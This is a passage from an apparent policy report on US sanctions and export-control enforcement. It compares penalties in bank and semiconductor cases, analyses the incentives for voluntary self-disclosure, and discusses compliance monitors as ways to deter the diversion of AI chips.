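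In the published version, Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) separate the legal rules from their enforcement. Some affiliates increased lending because their host countries had not adopted the sanctions. But affiliates also increased lending in host countries that had adopted the same sanctions as Germany and had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. Subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities, increased lending more than branches did. Efing and colleagues think differences in legal liability and compliance costs probably explain this.

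EU-only sanctions left more room for these shifts than UN sanctions, which all member states must enforce. US chip controls are closer to the EU case because no UN measure obliges Singapore or Malaysia to apply them. The German evidence suggests that persuading such a country to adopt a matching rule will achieve little if its officials do not enforce it. But the comparison has limits because a bank can move a loan to another office with some paperwork, while a smuggler must ship a server, which customs officers have a chance to stop.

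### Outside the banking industry

Banks are unusually easy to deter because they depend on access to dollars, handle many transactions that can each count as a violation, and can afford large fines. Early and Preble (2021), in *The Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, report that financial firms' share of OFAC's corporate cases fell from 37% under President Obama to 26% in President Trump's first term. They suggest that banks may have become better at complying, which would leave fewer large violators to catch.

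The fall in bank cases could also come from weaker detection. OFAC took 20% fewer actions in Trump's first term than in Obama's second, although the government was adding more than a thousand names a year to its sanctions lists. The office was also losing experienced staff, some to better-paid compliance jobs in companies. A list of penalties is not enough to determine how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from weaker detection.

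Early and Preble argue that the penalty formula is a poor deterrent outside finance because most other companies make far fewer transactions. Their example is Berkshire Hathaway, the investment conglomerate, which paid just over $4 million in 2020 for 144 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions. Its revenue the year before was more than $254 billion. They want Congress to set penalties according to the violator's industry and OFAC to pursue more very large cases.

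In a report on economic sanctions, CNAS (2019) recommended penalising a wider range of companies, large and small, because the government cannot catch every violator. Managers in neglected industries would then have examples from firms like their own. A freight company might ignore a fine on a French bank but take notice when OFAC fines a local competitor.

The objection about transaction numbers applies less to AI hardware, because a single unlawful server sale can be worth tens of millions of dollars and the maximum fine rises with the value of the sale.

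Two settlements from October 2026 show how differently a large bank and a small intermediary can fail. Bank of America, which OFAC had already penalised in 2014, agreed to pay $11.7 million for 475 apparent violations, the term OFAC uses in settlements for conduct it considers unlawful. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), four separate problems caused the violations. In one of them, the bank screened its payments, but its software chose routes using a vendor's directory that included blocked Russian banks. Transactions from all four problems totalled about $14.8 million, a tiny sum for a bank of that size.

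Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a Californian freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, paid $175,015 to settle with OFAC, or roughly $15,000 per employee. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) reports that the company arranged to ship a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier without recognising who the supplier was. Pegasus had told its staff in early 2023 to compare names, addresses and phone numbers with OFAC's list, but the checks had serious gaps. Even careful checks of this kind would have cleared a newly registered shell company, because its name would not yet have been on any list.

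## What did the largest settlements cost, and what changed afterwards?

Unlike trade totals, the official settlement documents give the value of the unlawful trade, the terms of the penalty and sometimes what happened to the people responsible. The table covers three European banks that broke sanctions and five companies that broke export controls. None of the eight settlements came with charges against an individual.

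| Company, year of settlement | Unlawful trade | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of trade | Years since first violation | Known departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lloyds, 2009 | Over $300 million | $350 million | About 1 | 14 | None announced |
| ABN Amro, 2010 | Hundreds of millions | $580 million, of which $80 million in 2005 | Unclear | 15 | None announced |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | $8.8 billion | $8.97 billion | 1.0 | 10 | 13 people |
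| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 2.7 | None announced |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 | 10 | Several of those involved |
| Exyte, 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 | 4.8 | None announced |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | 5.3 | Responsible staff and executives |
| Coastal, 2026 | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2, but nothing paid | 4.9 | None announced |

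A manager could not have predicted the penalty for a violation from this list. Seagate's unlawful sales were almost nine times as large as those of Applied Materials, yet its penalty was only slightly larger. If Applied Materials had paid the same percentage of its unlawful sales as Seagate did, its penalty would have been about $34 million.

### Banks that edited payment messages

A dollar payment between two foreign companies usually passes through a bank in New York, whose software checks the names in the payment message against the sanctions lists. Staff at the British bank Lloyds and the Dutch bank ABN Amro removed the names of Iranian and other sanctioned banks from these messages before sending them on, so the software found nothing to stop. Lawyers call this stripping. ABN Amro held such payments in a special queue until an employee could edit them.

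Both banks avoided conviction through deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a charge and drop it if the company keeps its promises. ABN Amro paid $80 million to regulators in 2005 and forfeited another $500 million in 2010 for unlawful payments and weak controls against money laundering. Royal Bank of Scotland had led a takeover of ABN Amro in 2007 and then needed a government rescue, so the British state bore much of the second penalty.

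BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving $8.8 billion through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It also sent Sudanese payments through "satellite banks", regional banks that held accounts with BNP in Geneva and hid the Sudanese origin of the money, roughly as a shell reseller hides the real buyer of servers. BNP's penalties totaled $8.97 billion, including the $963 million that OFAC assessed. New York's banking regulator also required 13 people to leave, including the group's chief operating officer, and barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars through New York for a year.

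BNP had plenty of warning. After ABN Amro's first penalty in 2005, a senior compliance officer at BNP in New York joked in an email that the secret was out, but the unlawful payments continued until 2012.

### Seagate and Cadence

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Two of the world's three hard disk drive makers stopped selling to Huawei. The third, the American company Seagate, announced that it would continue and became Huawei's only supplier of the drives. Over the next 13 months it supplied 7.4 million drives without a licence and extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit, according to BIS (2023).

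BIS said the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit on these sales. Seagate kept the profit, so a penalty of that size deters only a seller who thinks the chance of being caught is at least roughly half. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that Seagate would pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those instalments were worth about $230 million on the day of the settlement.

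Cadence's penalty was much heavier relative to the sales involved. The company agreed to forfeit all $45.3 million of the proceeds and to pay about $95.3 million in fines, after prosecutors and BIS each credited part of what it paid the other. The total, which appears in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), was 3.1 times the proceeds. But the first unlawful sale came ten years before the settlement. Discounted at 10% a year to the date of that sale, the penalty falls to about 1.2 times the proceeds.

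The people at Cadence who knew the customer best did not enforce export rules. When BIS listed the National University of Defense Technology in February 2015, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the same day that sales to it would need a licence. The university bought under another name, Central South CAD Center. The head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, and sales staff earned commissions tied to quotas, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

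Some of the warning signs reached managers outside China. A regional vice president wrote in 2016 that the customer designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the project that had led BIS to list the university. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. The finance team treated this as a question of whether the customer would pay. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to the customer.

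In January 2019, Cadence had asked the customer for a written assurance that no forbidden user was involved, but the sales evidently continued. A customer willing to use a false name will usually also sign a false assurance, which is a problem for chip sellers that rely on end-user statements.

Cadence's US lawyers froze the account in September 2020, after a change in BIS rules led them to check customers more closely. The company then moved the contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that a Cadence employee called the same customer. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, a week before BIS listed that company too.

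### Applied Materials and the South Korean route

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change their electrical properties. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 of the company's machines, of various kinds, for about $1.4 billion. Applied Materials built the main parts of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China.

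In spring 2020 Applied Materials' trade compliance group expected new restrictions on SMIC and began to discuss a "dual-build" process, which would move the last stage of production to South Korea. On 25 September BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including implanters. The company had made its last unlicensed direct shipment four days earlier. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, which extended the licence requirement to everything covered by US export rules.

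BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company filled SMIC's orders for implanters. Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine's modules and sent them to the company's South Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary and a local contractor completed and tested most of the modules, while the others stayed in storage unchanged. The subsidiary then shipped the equipment to SMIC. All other customers continued to receive their implanters from Gloucester.

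The company's export software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment passed an internal checklist. The checklist applied the mistaken customs-law test and gave heavy weight to the hours of labour done in South Korea. BIS concluded that the machines were American throughout.

Between March 2021 and June 2022 the company made 54 of these shipments, worth about $118 million. BIS also charged two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022, for a total of 56 violations and about $126 million.

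Applied Materials had applied for licences in late 2020 and was still waiting for answers when it started shipping from South Korea. Managers feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors in the meantime. They estimated that losing the implanter sales would cost $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion a year.

BIS (2026) imposed the statutory maximum and called it the second-highest penalty in its history. The penalty was only about a quarter of the annual loss the managers feared and about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion. Because the maximum depends on the value of the unlawful shipments, a company that breaks the rules on a few orders to keep a large customer can gain much more than the maximum penalty. It is not known how much of SMIC's other business depended on the South Korean shipments.

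BIS also required Applied Materials to conduct two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, one for 2026 and one for 2027. It imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it. The company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad in the years of the violations, so an active order would threaten most of its business. But the suspension clause lists only late payment and late audits as grounds for activating the order, not a new unlawful shipment.

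Whether this was evasion or error remains disputed. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), written by lawyers at a US firm, interprets the case as active evasion. The order and the company's announcement, Applied Materials (2026), both describe a misunderstanding. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, closed their inquiries without action. An honest mistake is plausible, but it concerned the customer the company was most anxious to keep, and staff set up a production line based on that mistake.

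### Small firms that did not know the rule

Exyte and Coastal also supplied SMIC, but the goods were much more ordinary. Exyte's case involved 884 items, mostly flowmeters and pressure gauges. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, its Chinese subsidiary knew that SMIC was the end user but did not realise a sale within China could need a US licence. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) puts the statutory maximum at $5.7 million. Exyte reported itself and paid about a quarter of that.

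Coastal, the Californian brush maker, had no formal export compliance programme. It sometimes shipped directly to SMIC instead of to its distributors, and it knew where all the brushes were going. It stopped after BIS told it about the licence requirement, according to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026).

BIS suspended Coastal's $1.7 million penalty for a year because the company had shown it had little ability to pay. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) lists the other terms, which include training within six months and an internal audit within nine.

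The law limited Applied Materials' penalty to a sum the company could easily afford, and Coastal's inability to pay reduced its penalty to a warning. That warning may be enough for Coastal, which appears to have needed guidance more than a fine. But a small reseller that knowingly broke the rules could also plead inability to pay.

### What changed inside the companies

The unlawful trade had stopped long before any of the five exporters settled, so the penalties did not end it. Seagate's last charged shipment came 19 months before its settlement, Coastal's almost two years before, and Exyte's and Applied Materials' more than three and a half years before. A rule change and closer legal review ended the conduct at Cadence, the company's own discovery of it ended it at Exyte, and an official inquiry ended it at Coastal.

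Cadence has since spent more on compliance. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), it hired experienced export control staff, formalised its training and improved its customer screening. Prosecutors reduced its fine by 20% for this work and for its cooperation, and decided that it did not need a compliance monitor. Cadence agreed to three years' probation and two internal audits.

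Applied Materials promised mainly to continue what it was already doing, such as training staff and running an anonymous hotline. The hotline has to operate in English, although the subsidiary that shipped the machines is in South Korea. Both companies' audits are internal. Cadence's first report is due in March 2027 and Applied Materials' in July 2027. As of December 2026, there is no outside evidence that the improved programmes catch more violations.

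BIS announced that the compliance staff and the senior trade and production executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for Applied Materials. BIS also calls many of the people involved in the Cadence case "now-former" employees in its order, but doesn't explain whether they resigned, retired or were dismissed.

Neither Cadence nor Applied Materials left China. Cadence dropped two customers, and Applied Materials must audit its Chinese sales because it still makes them.

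The two other makers of hard drives obeyed the Huawei rule as soon as it took effect, before anyone was fined. This gave Seagate a monopoly, which made breaking the rule more profitable. Seagate's penalty in April 2023 was the largest BIS had imposed on its own up to then, but smaller suppliers to SMIC kept selling. Coastal, which had nobody assigned to follow such cases, sold brushes until May 2024. Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) reports that Solventum, a medical products company from Minnesota, helped supply 87 filtration devices to a listed SMIC subsidiary in December 2023 and January 2024.

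### A cost of business?

There is a fairly strong case that fines have become a cost of business for exporters. Seagate's penalty was a little over a quarter of its unlawful sales, and Applied Materials could pay the maximum from about four days' revenue. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer interviewed by the sanctions risk research company Kharon (2026), thinks the size of the Applied Materials penalty partly reflects a perception that big companies take little notice of small penalties.

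The best evidence that a penalty against one firm changes how others behave comes from the banks. Several large banks stopped stripping soon after ABN Amro's first penalty in December 2005. Barclays and Credit Suisse stopped in 2006 and ING in 2007, years before their own settlements. They may have been reacting to ABN Amro's penalty, but US Treasury officials were also pressing European banks to drop Iranian clients in those years, and the UN imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006.

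BNP had continued its violations, but after its guilty plea it set up a sanctions compliance department in New York and began routing all of the group's dollar payments through its branch there, where US regulators could inspect them. Its net profit fell from €4.8 billion in 2013 to €157 million in 2014. The violations at large banks have also changed. Staff at ABN Amro edited payment messages by hand, whereas Bank of America's recent settlement concerned faults in its screening and routing. Not every bank changed after settling. Standard Chartered settled in 2012, as did HSBC, and paid again in 2019.

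Both views can be right because the banks faced a different threat. A European bank that loses access to dollars loses much of its international business, and New York's regulator showed in BNP's case that it would cut off part of that access. The equivalent for an exporter is an active denial order. BIS suspended its denial orders against Seagate and Applied Materials and did not impose one on Cadence. So far, chip and server companies have seen BIS threaten large American technology firms with exclusion but not impose it.

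### Who is missing from the list

The United States had leverage over all eight companies. The banks had New York branches and needed dollars, the American exporters had assets at home, and Exyte's settlement made its US export licences conditional on payment. The United States usually has no such leverage over a trading company in Hong Kong or Shenzhen with a rented office and no American customers.

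Such companies play only a minor part in these cases. BIS penalised Exyte for causing deliveries that Chinese suppliers made, and Coastal for sales through two Chinese distributors that the charging letter does not name. BIS added the buyers that used Cadence's products to the Entity List instead of fining them. It listed the Central South CAD Center alias in June 2022, 21 months after Cadence closed the account.

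The government therefore relies on sellers to question the intermediaries it cannot reach. Fisher-Owens told Kharon that exporters could until recently make a Chinese distributor disclose the full names of its end users, but that this has become harder since Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions. Some distributors will still cooperate to keep their American and European suppliers. A distributor set up to divert chips would also supply a name, and the seller would have to check whether it was real.

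## Does voluntary self-disclosure bring serious violations to light?

Companies often learn of their own violations long before an agency does, as Exyte did when it reviewed its sales in China. US agencies promise lighter treatment to companies that report themselves, but they generally cannot compel them to. In July 2023 OFAC, BIS and the Justice Department said that a company finding a violation "must promptly disclose and remediate". Crowell & Moring's *DOJ, OFAC, and BIS Issue "Tri-Seal Compliance Note" Focusing on Voluntary Self-Disclosures* notes that the announcement created no new duty and only explained the incentives.

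### What a disclosure is worth at OFAC

OFAC starts from a base penalty, which depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", or particularly serious. It judges whether a case is egregious mainly by whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and what its managers knew. The table gives the base penalties for violations under the emergency powers law, from eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*.

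| | Company disclosed it | OFAC learned of it another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | An amount from a schedule that rises with the transaction's value, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

Suppose a Texas company sells a $150,000 machine to a buyer in Iran. The statutory maximum penalty is $377,700, a fixed sum that applies because it is larger than twice the value of the sale. If the sale was a careless mistake and the company reports it, the base penalty is half the value of the sale, or $75,000. If the company says nothing and OFAC finds the sale, the base penalty is $200,000 under OFAC's schedule. If the company knew the sale was illegal and OFAC considers the case egregious, the base penalty is $188,850 with disclosure and $377,700 without.

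Disclosure therefore seems to save the careless company $125,000, but OFAC adjusts the base penalty. It generally takes 25% to 40% off for a company that did not disclose but cooperated substantially, and up to 25% off for a first violation. If the careless company did not disclose but received both reductions in full, and OFAC added them together, its penalty would fall from $200,000 to $70,000. If it disclosed and received the full first-violation reduction, it would pay about $56,000. Disclosure would then save only about $14,000, although OFAC can also reward further cooperation by a company that disclosed.

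OFAC gives no credit for voluntary disclosure if a government agency already knew about the violation or a substantially similar one, or if the report is misleading or materially incomplete. It also gives none for a report that an employee makes without senior management's authorisation. To earn credit, a company therefore has to report before the government learns of the violation, usually without knowing how close investigators are.

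The harshest cell of the table can produce very large fines over small sums. OFAC fined Gracetown, a New York property manager, $7.1 million over $103,750 of dealings that benefited a sanctioned Russian oligarch, because the fixed sum applies to each violation. According to Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes Penalty on Gracetown for Sanctions Violations* (2025), the company continued the dealings after OFAC notified it directly. OFAC also cited GVA Capital's failure to disclose when it imposed its maximum penalty of about $216 million, as Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025) reports. Both companies behaved much worse than a careless exporter, so their fines reflect more than a failure to disclose.

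### The offers from BIS and the Justice Department

Reports of trivial errors used to take BIS investigators' time away from serious ones. In 2022 BIS began to resolve minor or technical disclosures within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action, and to assign an agent and a lawyer to potentially significant ones. In 2023 it announced that it would count a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against a company. A September 2024 rule wrote both policies into the export regulations and let companies bundle minor violations into one short report each quarter, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024).

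The penalty for silence is weaker than it looks, because BIS must first discover the violation and then show that the company chose to hide it. A company that investigates and stays silent on its lawyers' advice risks this penalty, but a company that never investigates has made no such choice, so the policy may give some sellers another reason not to investigate. BIS also cannot raise a fine above the statutory maximum, however deliberate the silence was.

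Two recent cases show how much voluntary disclosure can reduce a penalty. Bosch disclosed its sales to Huawei and agreed to pay $36.2 million on about $72.4 million of goods, half their value. Applied Materials, which got no credit for disclosure, paid twice the value of its shipments, four times Bosch's rate. Peters called the Bosch settlement "an example of the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure" in BIS's *News and Updates*. Disclosure doesn't explain the whole difference, since Applied Materials' staff had repeatedly overridden the software blocking their shipments.

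The Justice Department now offers considerably better terms to companies that disclose their own crimes. Until 2026 its National Security Division, which handles sanctions and export cases, normally offered a company that disclosed, cooperated and fixed the problem a non-prosecution agreement without a criminal fine, under which prosecutors file no charges if the company keeps its promises. In March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime, under which it will instead decline to prosecute such a company unless there are aggravating circumstances. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control* (2026) reports that the division confirmed later that month that the policy covers its cases. The division had already declined to prosecute a NASA contractor in spring 2025 after the company reported one employee's export violations,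 according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

If a company reported in good faith but too late to qualify, or if its misconduct was serious, prosecutors will usually still offer a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no compliance monitor. Any fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. But Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that telling only a regulator generally does not count as self-disclosure. An exporter that thinks its breach was careless may tell only BIS, and then find that prosecutors think it was wilful.

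The Justice Department makes this offer to companies, not to the individuals who broke the law. *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* describes the policy as a way to pursue guilty individuals quickly. A manager who ran illegal sales therefore has good reason to keep the company from accepting the offer.

BIS has offered less in return for disclosure, and still fined Exyte and Bosch after they disclosed. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, concludes from the Exyte case that when semiconductors or listed parties are involved and a company's compliance programme was weak, BIS will penalise the company even if it discloses. The firm warns that if BIS becomes more aggressive, companies may deal with such problems internally instead of reporting them. A chip seller deciding whether to report would face these conditions.

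### When confessing pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) set out the standard economic theory of these bargains. Let S be the penalty for a company that is caught, D the penalty for one that confesses, and p the chance of being caught without confessing. A company that cares only about the expected cost confesses if

D < p × S, or p > D / S

For the wilful $150,000 sale, D is $188,850 and S is $377,700, so disclosure saves money only if the company thinks it has more than a 50% chance of being caught. For the careless sale, the threshold is 37.5%. It rises to about 80% if OFAC gives a silent company the full reductions for cooperation and a first violation. Legal fees and the cost of an internal investigation raise it further.

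Kaplow and Shavell showed that an agency can do better by setting the penalty for disclosure, D, just below the expected penalty for staying silent, p × S. A company with a 10% chance of paying $377,700 has an expected penalty of $37,770, and would confess if the penalty for confessing were slightly less. The expected penalty for breaking the law barely changes, so deterrence does not suffer. The government saves the cost of an investigation, and companies that dislike risk get a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. By this reasoning, OFAC's charge of $188,850 is too high to persuade such a company to confess, since it is five times the expected penalty.

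OFAC could offer a 90% discount instead, but it does not know each company's probability of being caught, p. A company with a 50% chance of being caught would then pay $37,770 if it disclosed, instead of an expected $188,850 if it stayed silent, and would have much less reason to obey the law. A uniform discount has to be either too small to get well-hidden violators to disclose or too generous to those investigators are about to find.

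Companies that break the rules for profit are especially unlikely to disclose it. If a seller earns a 50% margin, would keep that profit even if caught, and faces a fine of twice the shipment's value, it will break the law only if it thinks its chance of being caught is below 25%. OFAC and BIS usually cut the fine by about half for voluntary disclosure, so the seller will confess only if it later puts that chance above 50%. Its estimate has to more than double, perhaps because an employee complains or a customer receives a subpoena. The Treasury also pays rewards to whistleblowers, which gives employees a reason to report. A firm that broke the rules through carelessness never made this calculation, and may report a violation it discovers simply because it wants to comply.

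The calculation also changes for a firm that needs US licences. Suppose being caught would lead to a denial order costing three times the shipment's value, on top of the fine, and disclosure would avoid that order. S is then five times the value and D is one times the value, so disclosure costs less on average than silence once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. The same reasoning applies to a company that fears a criminal conviction, so the Justice Department's offer is worth more to a listed server maker than any reduction in a civil fine.

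### Unicat, where the new owners confessed

Unicat Catalyst Technologies, a Texas company, sells catalysts for oil refineries and steel mills. OFAC (2025) describes how the company's chief executive and co-founder, Mani Erfan, arranged sales to Iran although he knew that US law banned them. Unicat routed orders through its Dutch affiliate, used a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and had most of the goods shipped directly from China. The Dutch affiliate's staff advised refineries in Iran and arranged payment in cash. Employees began calling Iran "I" in emails, and one sales manager advised keeping the country's name out of subject lines.

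The board put the Iranian business on its agenda in December 2018 but did not stop it, and sales continued until February 2021. Several people could have told the government during those years, but no one disclosed the sales until the company changed hands.

White Deer, a private equity firm, bought Unicat and combined it with a British company. During the sale, the previous owners had assured White Deer that Unicat complied with sanctions and export controls. In mid-2021 the new chief executive learned of a pending deal with an Iranian customer on a first visit to the Texas headquarters, and cancelled it. White Deer and the new management hired lawyers and reported the violations to the Justice Department, OFAC and BIS about a month later, before the internal investigation was complete.

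The Justice Department gave Unicat a non-prosecution agreement and declined to prosecute White Deer, the first buyer to receive a declination under the department's 2024 policy on violations found after an acquisition. Erfan pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering and agreed to pay $1.6 million. OFAC considered the case egregious, but disclosure halved the base penalty from the $8.04 million maximum to $4.02 million, and Unicat settled for $3.88 million.

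The agencies credited Unicat's payments against one another, so its total bill for the sanctions and export violations was about $3.9 million. Its unlawful sales had brought in $3.33 million. The company also paid $1.66 million in customs charges that it had avoided by undervaluing imports from China, and sought reimbursement from the previous owners.

This disclosure uncovered serious, deliberate and concealed violations. But the people who confessed had not committed them and had no profits or jobs to protect by staying silent. The chance of getting caught had also risen, because new managers and lawyers now knew about the sales. A similar disclosure could follow if an investor bought a server reseller and examined its old orders, but a reseller set up only for smuggling is unlikely to attract such a buyer.

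### What companies report

OFAC publishes its penalties but does not regularly publish how many disclosures it receives, and BIS has mainly publicized growth rates. In early 2023, most of a year after the fast track for minor cases began, BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*.

Later figures were more favourable. NYU's *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* reports that disclosures of potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80% in fiscal 2023. In 2024, BIS announced that significant disclosures had risen by nearly 30% in the twelve months after the new policies, compared with the twelve months before.

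Neither percentage comes with a total, so an 80% rise could mean an increase from 10 to 18 or from 100 to 180. The United States also imposed sweeping export controls on Russia in early 2022 and new chip controls on China that October. Companies suddenly had many more rules they could violate, so serious disclosures might have risen without any change in disclosure policy.

Public settlements give a rough idea of which violations companies report. Of six BIS cases against exporters (Seagate, Cadence, Applied Materials, Bosch, Exyte and Coastal), two, Bosch's and Exyte's, began with a disclosure. Those two account for about 6% of the unlawful trade in the six cases, or about 30% excluding Seagate's large sales. Six prominent cases cannot establish a disclosure rate for all violations.

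The goods in the disclosed cases were also less sensitive. Bosch sold sensors with uses in phones and cars, and Exyte sold mostly gauges, while the undisclosed sales included Cadence's design software and Applied Materials' chipmaking machines. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, did disclose a large sale of $17.1 million in wafers to a listed Chinese company, and paid a $500,000 penalty, about 3% of the wafers' value. But it attributed the sale to a data-entry error, the kind of mistake one would expect a company to report.

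Most minor disclosures never become public. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* counts 455 warning letters and only 53 completed administrative actions, some of which had nothing to do with corporate violations. BIS does not normally publish warning letters, which can result from tips and inspections as well as disclosures. The share of public cases that began with a disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how many companies disclose violations.

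### Lessons from environmental law

Researchers know more about self-reporting in US environmental law. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run an audit policy for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that meets every condition pays none of the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA can still take what the company gained by not complying. OFAC normally gives a discount of only half.

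Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies reported under this policy with those the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, more often failures to file reports and less often emissions violations. A company can clear its record of a missed filing at little cost, but correcting an illegal discharge may require rebuilding part of its plant.

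The policy's limits explain some of this pattern. The EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm and those found through legally required monitoring, which covers many emissions. Serious violations may also be rarer among companies careful enough to audit themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a disclosure program by the number of reports it receives. BIS could receive 100 reports of paperwork errors and none of servers diverted to China.

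Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that a facility was more likely to disclose under the policy if it had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if the law gave it immunity for what it reported. This fits the theory well, since an inspection raises p and immunity lowers D. But fear of being caught may not be the only cause, because regulators do not choose their targets at random and an inspection can also teach a manager about a problem.

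A later study by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less. Disclosing even a small violation can therefore help an agency decide which companies need less attention. In chip enforcement, the danger is that a seller could report trivial errors to earn trust and then receive less scrutiny on its large orders.

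### Who could report diverted chips?

Several companies handle a server between the chip maker and the final user, and each sees part of the route.

| Company | What it may know | Why it might keep quiet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | Its direct buyers, and repair requests from unexpected places | It may have broken no law itself, and a report could cost it a customer |
| Server maker | Delivery addresses, serial numbers and who asks for support | The order may be worth many millions of dollars |
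| Reseller | The next buyer and the source of the money | It is often the company that broke the law |
| Freight forwarder | The consignee and any onward booking | It may not know the goods need a licence |
| Data-centre operator | Whether the servers arrived and stayed | It may be helping to hide their absence |

The companies with the best reason to cooperate often haven't committed a violation themselves. If a server maker lawfully sells to a Malaysian reseller that secretly sends the machines to Shenzhen, the diversion is the reseller's violation, and the server maker's report is a tip about someone else. BIS encourages such tips by promising credit if they lead to enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* explains that the company can use this credit in a later case against it, even over unrelated conduct.

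Reporting another company's violations is probably more useful against chip diversion than self-disclosure, because the person reporting doesn't have to admit guilt. A competitor that loses an order to a suspiciously cheap reseller also has a commercial reason to report it. The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* puts the increase in reports about third parties at 33% in fiscal 2023. But the credit for reporting is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to need it, and a seller that benefits from an order has a much more immediate reason not to report its doubts.

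Self-disclosure is most likely when a legitimate company has shipped to the wrong customer by mistake, or when honest managers discover what a subsidiary has done. It is less likely when senior people are involved in the violation. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The charges are unproved, but if they are true, someone with the authority to disclose the violations to the government also faced up to 20 years in prison for them.

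A professional smuggler has almost no reason to confess. A shell company with few assets cannot pay even half the fine, so the discount is worth nothing to it. Confessing would also end the business, expose its customers and give prosecutors evidence against the organiser, whom the Justice Department's promise to companies does not protect.

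## Do compliance monitors prevent repeat violations?

A company that would never report its own violations may still have to accept an outside compliance monitor who will. The monitor is often a former prosecutor who works with a team of lawyers and accountants for several years. Monitors can help a careless firm learn to comply, but if a firm breaks the rules on purpose, a monitor mainly raises the chance that it gets caught.

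### How a monitorship works

Under the Justice Department procedure in Galeotti (2025), *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, the company proposes three to five candidates for monitor and names its first choice. Candidates must have had no ties to the company for the previous two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a committee that includes an ethics official. The Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision.

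By contrast, New York's Department of Financial Services appoints its own monitors, and BIS has also picked one. Who chooses may matter, because a monitor who hopes for nominations from other companies has a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness.

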